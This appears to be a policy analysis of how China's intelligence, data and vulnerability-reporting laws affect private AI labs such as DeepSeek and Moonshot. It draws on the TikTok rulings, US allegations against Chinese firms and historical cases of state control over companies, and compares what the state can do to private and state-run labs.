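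The study's most quoted figure is an estimate that companies give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These flaws go to a database that the MSS runs with 151 partner companies, up from 15 in 2016, and that is separate from reporting under the 2021 rule. Partners in the top tier must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical, and lower tiers have lower quotas. The estimate is the sum of these quotas rather than a count of actual submissions, so the true number is smaller if companies miss their targets and larger if they exceed them.

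These companies apply to join, presumably because the status helps them win customers. Private firms are cooperating with an intelligence service on a large scale, and there is no sign that anyone had to invoke Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law to make them do so.

The 2021 rule had one measurable effect. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, but in 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso think the likely cause is that the rule forbids publishing a flaw before it is fixed. But if the industry ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws, the reports would have appeared once the manufacturers released fixes, so Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry does not pass the flaws on. One foreign manufacturer told them that it reported its own flaws to the ministry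 as required, heard nothing back about flaws that others had found, and received far fewer reports from China than before.

It is reasonable to infer that the MSS uses the reported flaws for hacking, but nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's compulsory report to an MSS operation. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and thought the reporting rule was a likely cause. The security firm Recorded Future had earlier found that the MSS's own database was slow to publish serious flaws, apparently so that hackers could use them first. Security companies with access to the reports could also use them defensively, to detect attacks before a fix exists.

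China's foreign ministry told reporters that the rule aims to prevent leaks of flaws and expressly supports telling the maker, "including foreign organizations", according to Insurance Journal (2025). This matches the rule's text, but the complaint is about who else learns of the flaws. The same article reported that leaked documents from i-Soon, a private hacking contractor, suggested another source of flaws. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied the logs and concluded that the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a security ministry.

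Critics warned from the start that the database would be a tempting target for theft. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programs that pay people to report software flaws, told The Record in 2021 that other countries might copy the rule and build their own collections of unfixed flaws that adversaries could steal (*Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*).

AI may now be making such a collection less valuable, because a secret flaw is of little use to a spy once everyone's model can find it. The journalist Chang Che has argued that China became good at gathering flaws but stayed bad at fixing them, which matters more when AI lets many people find the same flaw at once. According to figures relayed by InternetUA in November 2026, a week after a critical flaw in the web language PHP was disclosed, the United States had fixed more than a quarter of its exposed services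 and China had fixed 4%. Security researchers had found that flaw with an OpenAI model. An unreleased Chinese model that finds flaws other models miss would be very valuable, and the two-day rule does not require a lab to report that it has one.

### What US officials say about AI labs

The allegations about AI developers are more dramatic than anything in the Yahoo or Zoom cases, but there is much less public evidence for them.

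In June 2025, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official also said that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had used shell companies in Southeast Asia to get American chips it could not legally buy. The most specific evidence was that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related organisations. Reuters could not verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

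The count does not by itself show that DeepSeek cooperated with the military. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military institute can ask contractors for a system built on DeepSeek without the company knowing. The official made the more important claim that DeepSeek's help went beyond this, but published no evidence for it. The word "willingly" also suggests that DeepSeek helped by choice, which makes the case a weaker example of assistance compelled by law.

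In February 2025, as governments were starting to restrict DeepSeek, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. This promise does not rule out extensive access by the police and state security, because Article 35 of the Data Security Law makes it legal for them to obtain data.

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States. The memo, which the newspaper said drew on declassified intelligence, claimed that Alibaba gave the government and the military access to customers' IP addresses, wifi information and payment records, and that employees had passed on previously unknown software flaws. The newspaper said it could not verify the claims, and the White House did not publish the memo. Alibaba called the assertions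 "complete nonsense". The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing would never require companies to break local laws by handing over data stored abroad, but its reply, too, did not address data stored in China.

If the memo is accurate, it describes the most serious known case of cooperation by a private AI developer. It may well be based on good intelligence, because American agencies collect a lot on China and would not want to reveal how. But the US government was also trying to limit Chinese firms' access to chips and customers, and readers cannot check what it left out.

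Unlike the other two, the third allegation concerns what the labs took from American companies, and a lab can copy a model such as Claude for purely commercial reasons. In an advisory on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. There is more public evidence for this accusation than for the other two because Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, gave detailed figures for its own models. The CAC's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot in September suggests that part of the state was unhappy with how they had carried out the distillation.

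### What courts and regulators concluded about TikTok

Foreign courts and regulators have mostly avoided the question of whether any of this happened. They have asked whether Chinese law would allow it.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The court accepted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist intelligence work and to give the government the power to access the private data the company holds. It took that description from a congressional committee's report and did not interpret any article of Chinese law or discuss phrases such as "in accordance with law". This was normal, because American judges usually defer to Congress and the executive on foreign threats.

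The court thought the government could reasonably infer that China might use ByteDance to get Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so, and did not require proof of a demand. The main opinion did not rely on the classified evidence the government had submitted, and Justice Gorsuch welcomed that in a separate opinion.

The appeals court had examined the facts in more detail a month earlier. It recorded the government's admission that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. But it noted that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction, and it cited the government's claim that ByteDance had censored content outside China to meet Chinese demands. The public record in this case, the most important American one, contained this allegation of past cooperation but no documented order.

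Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates TikTok for most of the EU, based its May 2025 decision on European rules for data transfers. These rules let a company send personal data abroad only if the data will have protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. TikTok staff in China could view European users' data remotely, which counts as sending it there. TikTok therefore had to show that the Chinese authorities could not access the data in ways that European law would forbid.

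Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that TikTok had failed to show that European users' data accessed from China received protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. TikTok's own assessment had identified the National Intelligence Law, the Counter-espionage Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Anti-Terrorism Law as differing materially from European standards. The commission found that the company had not properly assessed or dealt with the resulting risk. It fined TikTok €530 million, including €45 million for failing to tell users about the data transfers to China, and ordered it to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months.

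TikTok said it had never received a request for European users' data from the Chinese authorities and had never given them any. The commission could impose the fine even if this was true. TikTok damaged its credibility by telling the inquiry that it did not store European data in China, then admitting in April 2025 that it had found some there.

The Irish decision is more informative about Chinese law than the American one because it rests on TikTok's own legal analysis of named statutes. But TikTok assessed those statutes to compare them with European privacy law, so it had no reason to work out how often the MSS uses them.

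### DeepSeek in Europe and the United States

Governments have used the same kind of reasoning against DeepSeek, with less legal argument:

| Authority | What it did | What it concluded about Chinese law | Did it need proof of a demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Nothing; it objected that DeepSeek had explained too little and denied that EU law applied | No |
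| Berlin's data protection commissioner, June 2025 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Chinese authorities have far-reaching rights of access to data that Chinese companies hold | No; DeepSeek had to show equivalent protection |
| Czech government, July 2025 | Barred DeepSeek from state bodies | As a Chinese company, DeepSeek must cooperate with Chinese state bodies | No |
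| US Department of Homeland Security, October 2026 | Barred federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and told them to remove any they had | No reasons in China Daily's report | No; the notice concerns government purchases |

The American notice became public on October 19, 2026. The next day, China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate (China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026)). The ministry's reply resembles the embassy's on Alibaba. It addresses obeying foreign law, but not what a company does when officers ask for data on a server in Hangzhou.

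DeepSeek's privacy policy tells users of its online chatbot that the company stores their data in China and may disclose it to the authorities, according to Free Press Journal's *Cheap Chinese AI Models Like DeepSeek Raise Data Privacy, National Security* (2026), an agency summary of a *Guardian* article. Most online services, including American ones, have a similar disclosure clause, so this one isn't evidence that DeepSeek has handed over any data. The clause could still matter in a dispute, as a similar one did in Shi Tao's case.

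Berlin objected to the DeepSeek app because it sends prompts to China. That objection would not apply to a German company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines, because the prompts would stay there. The company's risk would come from how the model behaves, and a finding about Chinese rights of access to data is of little use in assessing that risk.

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) lists reactions to China's spying and the 2017 law, including Australia's and Sweden's exclusion of Huawei and ZTE from 5G networks, India's ban on TikTok, and the closure of a Chinese-owned hotel beside a Swiss airbase. It concludes that the only prudent course is to treat all Chinese citizens and companies as potential intelligence collectors.

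A government can sensibly act on legal risk alone to protect a telephone network or a fighter base, because one successful operation would do enormous damage and other suppliers exist. But legal risk alone is a bad rule for dealing with more than a billion people. No Chinese engineer or company could do anything to pass the test, and it treats a researcher who has lived in Toronto for 20 years like a state contractor. The article also assumes that the law was meant to turn everyone into intelligence collectors, which goes well beyond the text of Article 7.

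### The missing order

No order to an AI lab under the National Intelligence Law appears to have become public by early December 2026, and none of the cases above contains one to any other kind of company. There are no figures for how many requests Chinese labs receive, or how often they hand over chat logs or object. Outsiders have not seen any request for model weights or engineers' time.

This absence is not reassuring, because orders do not normally become public. Anyone who learns of a request must keep it secret, and Yahoo withheld its order even from a Hong Kong regulator more than two years after receiving it. The known cases came out under unusual circumstances. A Chinese court named Yahoo in a verdict, and the company's parent in California had to answer to Congress. Zoom kept its records where American prosecutors could subpoena them. DeepSeek has no American parent, and an American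 subpoena would be of little use in Hangzhou, where it is based. The known cases therefore mostly involve foreign companies, although Chinese ones are surely easier for the MSS to approach.

The lack of public reports is still some evidence that agencies have not been making labs plant backdoors in models for foreign customers or routinely taking over their chips. Many engineers would have had to know about either practice, and some trace of it would probably have emerged by now. Chinese labs employ thousands of people, some of whom have since moved abroad, and the i-Soon leak shows that even a security contractor's files can become public. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against requests for particular users' records, because one employee in a compliance department can handle those.

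## What still separates a private lab from a state-run one

No order to an AI lab has become public, so the known cases can't show how much a lab gains by being private. A more useful comparison is what the party-state could do to private and state-run labs. An owner has at least six separate powers over a lab. The state already has some of these powers over private labs almost in full, and others hardly at all.

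### Six powers over a lab

| Power | What a state owner has | What the state has over a private lab | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what the lab has built | Regular reports, budget reviews and its own appointees in management | Officers can question staff, inspect systems and take files, once they know to look | Anything nobody asks about; none of the security laws makes a lab report an unreleased model |
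| Obtaining the model weights | It orders a copy | Officers can take a copy with their own agency's approval | Some room to delay or narrow the request |
| Making staff work on a task | It assigns them and pays them | Agencies can require "necessary" help, at no set rate | How hard the staff try |
| Setting the research agenda | It sets targets and budgets | No direct power, though contracts, licences and state investors bring influence | Nearly all of it |
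| Appointing and removing leaders | It picks them and can move them | No power to appoint, though an investigation can take a founder away | The choice of who runs the firm, including any successor |
| Stopping work or a transfer | It refuses permission | Officials can block a sale, an export or a trip, suspend a service in an emergency, and classify some work | Routine decisions, including most open releases after registration |

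Being private does very little to stop China's security agencies from getting a lab's weights, or its economic ministries from blocking the lab's sale to a foreign buyer.

Private and state-run labs still differ greatly in who chooses their leaders. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) reports that the Party's Organization Department appoints and evaluates the top executives at the fifty or so biggest companies owned by the central government. SASAC, the agency that holds the state's shares, appoints those at the rest. The Party and SASAC also rotate executives between companies in the same industry, as they did in telecoms in 2004 and 2007. No security law provides for the equivalent at private labs, which would be the Party sending DeepSeek's founder to run Moonshot and Moonshot's to run Zhipu. The nearest power is in the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets regulators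 temporarily bar a manager responsible for a serious violation from senior posts, but the owners would still choose the replacement.

An officer can inspect almost anything in a private lab, but first has to suspect that there is something worth inspecting. This makes the power to learn what a lab has built weaker than it looks on paper.

### One breakthrough in two labs

Suppose that in the same week, two Chinese labs each build a model that can do most AI research itself. Each model proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, reads the results and decides what to try next, while a few dozen people check its work. One lab belongs to a state-owned group in Beijing, and the other is a private company in Hangzhou. Neither has announced anything. The timings below are guesses, but every step uses powers the state already has.

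The state first has to find out about the model. The director of the Beijing lab would probably report it within days, because the officials who read the report also decide the director's next job. The risk is that the director will exaggerate. Officials who fund many labs must hear about breakthroughs all the time, so they could take weeks to work out that this one is real.

The founder in Hangzhou has no duty to tell anyone about the new system, and officials who learn of it may restrict the staff's travel, forbid a release and send people to monitor the project. But the founder also needs chips, because the number of experiments a model can run limits how useful it is for research. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi summarised in October 2026, reported that the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose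 from about 15 million yuan to 19 million in four months. That is more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek had just raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), which would buy about 44,000 chips if it were all spent on these servers. American data centres deploy hundreds of thousands, according to a Brookings Institution researcher's testimony to a US House of Representatives committee in April (Chan 2026). A founder who wanted to run the new system at full scale would therefore have a strong motive to ask the government for chips and explain why.

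If the founder says nothing, the news could still get out through an investor, the firm's Party committee, an engineer who talks to the MSS, or a series of suspiciously good releases. That might take a week or half a year. Ownership probably affects the speed of this step more than the other three.

When the state next wants a copy of the model, the head of Hangzhou's state security bureau can approve the request, and officers could have the private lab's files the same day. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) might wait longer for a copy from the state-run lab in Beijing. That lab's parent group gets the model immediately, but the MSS is a different part of the state and has to ask for it. The Intelligence Law obliges other state bodies to cooperate, but a ministry that has just acquired the most valuable system in the country may not hurry to share it.

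The state would get a less reliable copy of an AI system from a private lab than from one it owns. Besides its weights, a system that runs experiments needs the software that schedules them, and it works much better with a record of what it has already tried. A founder could hand over two-month-old weights without the software or the record, and officers from the Ministry of State Security might not notice, whereas a state owner with its own engineers on the project would. Cheating the ministry would be very dangerous for a founder, so outright fraud is unlikely, but a grudging and incomplete handover is plausible.

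The state's copy of the system also goes out of date unusually fast, because the system's purpose is to build its successor. If the lab improves it every two weeks, a copy taken in March is several versions behind by May. The state would have to keep taking new copies or station someone at the lab.

The third step is getting people to run it. The state-run lab's parent group in Beijing reassigns a team and pays it from the budget. An agency can require help from the engineers at the private lab in Hangzhou, but the company's own products fall behind, and the agency has no good way to tell a careful effort from a lazy one. Ownership matters less here than it normally would, because this system needs only the few people who know how to operate it. Computing power is the scarce resource, and the state owner has a clear advantage in getting it because the Intelligence Law's list of property that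 officers may requisition leaves out computers.

The state-run lab's staffing problem may instead be that the best people went elsewhere. State firms are not known for paying as well as start-ups. In 2009, ministries limited executives at central state-owned companies to twenty times the average employee's pay. So assuming that both labs make the breakthrough in the same week favors the state-run lab in Beijing.

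The last difference is secrecy. The parent group can ask to have the Beijing project classified, perhaps within days, and some of its staff will already have clearances. The private lab must keep any request from the MSS secret, but it has no such duty about the model itself until someone classifies it. Meanwhile, dozens of engineers without clearances know about the model, and some investors may too. Disclosure rules further complicate secrecy for Zhipu and MiniMax. Both are listed in Hong Kong, where companies normally have to disclose price-sensitive news, with exceptions that include trade secrets.

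A private founder who believes in open models could publish the weights, and nobody could undo that. The director of a state-run lab could do the same, but would have much less reason to. For a government that wants to keep the system to itself, the risk of publication matters far more than a few weeks' delay in getting a copy.

### The view that the laws erase the difference

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report in November that when an American company adopts an AI model, it also brings in the influence of the people who developed it. They added, "Increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing."

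Cory (2026) makes the better legal argument in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He says "the obligations run one way", because companies must classify, protect and localise their data and ask permission before moving it, while neither independent courts nor disclosure rules limit the state's access.

Ownership is valuable partly because it lets the owner refuse other people the use of what they own. If a founder can't refuse the state on anything important, he or she runs the lab only until the state wants something else. The state might even prefer this to owning the lab, because it can still take a copy of whatever succeeds while private investors pay for the failures.

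That argument is hard to rebut for model weights but much weaker for the rest of the lab. The state can demand access to a lab and take its technology without directing its research. Cory's points establish that nothing checks the state when it acts, but not that it acts often or tells labs what to research.

The committees' evidence is mostly about financial dependence on the state rather than the laws. According to their report, leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. This dependence would exist even if China had never passed an intelligence law. It is a reason to think that private labs are slowly becoming less private, but it doesn't show that the statutes already made them part of the state.

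CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that the widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Party leverage abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, a foreign bank choosing a model has little reason to care who owns the lab. But this argument is about dependence on models already in use, so it doesn't help establish who would control an unreleased one.

### Ownership and control before AI

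Well before the National Intelligence Law, some scholars doubted that ownership was much of a guide to who controlled a Chinese company. Milhaupt and Zheng argued that the state had less control over state-owned companies than its shares suggested, and more over private ones.

State-owned companies have sometimes ignored the state's orders. In March 2010, SASAC ordered 78 central state-owned companies to leave real estate because it was not their main business. By December 2012, fewer than a quarter had complied, and many had expanded their property business. SASAC also planned to fold about two dozen smaller companies into a new holding company. The companies resisted, and the holding company had acquired only one of them a year after it opened.

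When the state made its own firms comply, it often acted as a regulator. In 2013, two state-owned liquor makers, Maotai and Wuliangye, were punishing distributors for selling too cheaply. The planning agency called in their executives and warned them about the antimonopoly law, though the state could have used its shares to stop them. The CAC later called in private AI labs in much the same way.

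Private firms were not very independent of the state. Of China's 100 largest private companies, 95 had a founder or controller who was or had been a member of a state or Party body, usually a largely symbolic one. So did eight of the ten largest internet companies. The carmaker Geely received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, equal to more than half its net profit. In 2010, the planning agency told cooking oil producers, including private ones, to freeze their prices for four months. They complied, although cooking oil was not on the published list of price-controlled goods.

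Rizhao Steel is the most alarming case for a founder. In 2008, the Shandong provincial government drew up a plan to restructure the province's steel industry. Du Shuanghua, who owned the private and fast-growing Rizhao, objected repeatedly and moved 30% of its assets into a company listed in Hong Kong. In 2009, Shandong Steel, a major state-owned producer, took 67% of Rizhao anyway.

A government that could do this to a steelmaker could presumably do it to an AI lab.

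Milhaupt and Zheng call their evidence circumstantial. It is now more than a decade old and comes mostly from ordinary economic policy. A state company that keeps a profitable property business against orders might behave very differently if the MSS asked for a file. Nor do they claim that ownership is irrelevant. They read the frequent rotation of executives as a sign that the state lacks better ways to control them. That may be right, but the ability to replace a lab's director at short notice still gives the state real power.

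A company can be state-owned without being state-run. State-owned companies held 51% of the holding company that was the largest shareholder in ZTE, the telecoms equipment maker. Under the so-called ZTE model, the state shareholders handed management to the private minority in exchange for a guaranteed minimum return. An AI lab could be set up the same way, so a list of shareholders alone wouldn't reveal who runs it.

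In 2019, Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke pointed out that a trade union committee held about 99% of Huawei's parent company. Because Chinese trade unions answer to a Party-led federation, Balding and Clarke suggested that Huawei might effectively belong to the state.

In a reply translated by the newsletter Pekingnology as *Who Really Owns Huawei?*, the Beijing law professor Wang Jun argues that Huawei's union is only a vehicle for holding employees' shares. (The newsletter's author works for Xinhua but describes the translation as a personal project.) More than 96,000 shareholding employees elected a commission of 115 representatives, which in practice makes the decisions shareholders normally make. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1% and can veto some of its decisions. *Why is Huawei's Ownership So Strange?* (Hawes 2020) reaches much the same view, and reports that Clarke later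 conceded the suggestion of state ownership was hypothetical. That suggestion had assumed that the union itself exercised control.

Wang and Hawes probably have the stronger argument about Huawei's shares. Hawes found no state control through the shareholding, but still concluded that the company is open to political pressure because it needs good relations with the Party. Their argument about ownership therefore does little to settle whether the state controls Huawei.

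State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% in the first, according to Zhidongxi's summary. These figures are shares of the money raised in each round, and the state's stake in the company is much smaller. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put DeepSeek's value at about 400 billion yuan after the first round. Even if the second round valued the company no higher, the state's stake from both rounds would be less than 6%.

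Voting power is even more lopsided. In the first round, every investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity held by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, give up its voting rights and stay in for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The state fund's exemption suggests that Liang could impose these terms on Tencent but not on the government. Zhidongxi does not say whether the second round had the same terms.

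State money is common across Chinese technology. China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026) reports that state-linked investors accounted for more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier. A founder who wants to avoid state money altogether may have few options besides the big internet companies.

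### Founders with their own plans

Liang put around 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first funding round, which totaled 50 billion. A source told Jiang that Liang had also assured investors that DeepSeek wanted to work only on making its models more intelligent.

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Their national programmes push AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, while companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. If a ministry had set DeepSeek's research aims, it would probably have asked for work with more immediate practical uses.

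On one view, the power to demand a lab's help is very different from the power to direct its daily work. The Ministry of State Security may get whatever it asks for, but the founder still decides what the lab tries to build, who pays for it and when to release it. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which fits a system where the state sets the conditions and several firms choose their own strategies. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls the competition among Chinese AI developers brutal, which supports this view because a single owner would have had little reason to make its labs compete that hard.

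Release decisions also suggest, though less clearly, that the state does not run private labs day to day. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An intelligence service in daily charge of Zhipu would have had a good reason to keep such a model to itself, but Zhipu released it to everyone, including the people who defend American networks.

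The committees see open release as a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. They cite the State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They may be right that the leadership favors open models in general. But encouraging releases is very different from having officials in Beijing approve each one, and registration with the commerce ministry began only in October.

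The weakness of this third view is that founders' freedom is mostly untested. The government wants good Chinese models and DeepSeek wants to build them, so they have had little to disagree about. Chinese founders also know what the state would dislike and can avoid it without being told. Outsiders can't tell how many projects a founder has dropped for that reason.

### What a late discovery costs the state

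According to Stan, the CAC investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot only after an American company's report prompted it to. This is evidence against the view that the laws erase the difference between private and state-run labs. If the state had been running these labs, someone in it should have noticed that they were sending police and military work to a competitor in California.

This is only one imperfect case. The MSS may have known more than the CAC. The state may also not know what the companies it owns are doing, as SASAC's trouble with its property developers suggests. And a relay buried in network traffic is easier to miss than a model that transforms a lab's research, since many employees would know about the model and some would brag about it. Still, if the state can overlook something that damages its own security, it can probably overlook a research result for a few months.

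A few months' delay might not matter, because the state can still get the lab's latest model, its notes and the people who made it, even if it never directed the work. The unwinding of the Manus sale shows how far the state will go after the fact. The Rizhao Steel case suggests that officials could probably find a way to take the lab itself if they wanted it.

If the state steps into a private lab late, it can't recover what has already left the country, such as published weights. It also arrives after the founder has decided what to build, how to train it, which safety tests to run, whether to slow down when a test goes badly, and whether to depend on American chips. Officials can order changes, but the system's character may be largely fixed by then, and the state's own experts may not understand it.

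A founder's independence gives little assurance that a powerful Chinese AI system would stay out of the security services' hands. It matters much more for how carefully the lab builds the system, which could be safer or more dangerous than one built by a ministry, depending on how cautious the founder is.

### When the state has more reason to act

The state's limited interest in running private labs is most of what now protects them from state control. No law stops the Party from stationing officials in a lab or making state investment conditional on votes and board seats. Officials would have more reason to take both steps as a lab's system got closer to AGI.

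They already discussed some of it with AI companies at commerce ministry meetings in the summer of 2026. Reuters' account in The Straits Times also describes a roundtable of Chinese legal experts that May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Participants proposed requiring only a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. They also proposed that the state bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them for domestic use, which would take the release decision for those models away from founders.

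The state could also easily close the gap in what it knows about private labs, without changing who owns them. Officials could require labs to report large training runs or tests in which a model does its own research. They could also station people on site. The police announced a similar plan in 2015, to open security offices inside major internet companies.

If China tightened its control over private AI labs, it would not be unusual. In June 2026, an American order restricted the models of Anthropic, which is also privately owned. An American lab can at least challenge such an order in an independent court, but Anthropic's owners also found that private ownership gave them less freedom as their models became more powerful.

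The party-state might stop short of running the labs itself. A takeover could drive researchers away, or they might stay but do less. It would also confirm what foreign critics say and make Chinese models harder to sell. It might not even give the state reliable control, if Milhaupt and Zheng are right about how state companies behave. A sensible official might instead leave the founder in charge, place two trusted people inside the company and take a copy of every new version of its models.

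A lab managed like that would still be private by the definition used for DeepSeek and Moonshot, because its owners would have chosen its leaders. But the founder would have lost most of the freedom to publish a result or keep it secret, and could control the research agenda only while officials were happy with it. Of the six powers, the state would probably take over the appointment of leaders last, since it could get nearly everything else without appointing them.

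All of this assumes that officials would know when a lab had built AGI. There is unlikely to be an announcement, and Chan's testimony suggests that Beijing has been paying more attention to AI in factories than to AGI. A founder who had spent years working only on AGI might recognise it several months before anyone in government did. During those months the founder, not the state, would decide how fast to go, what to test and whom to tell.
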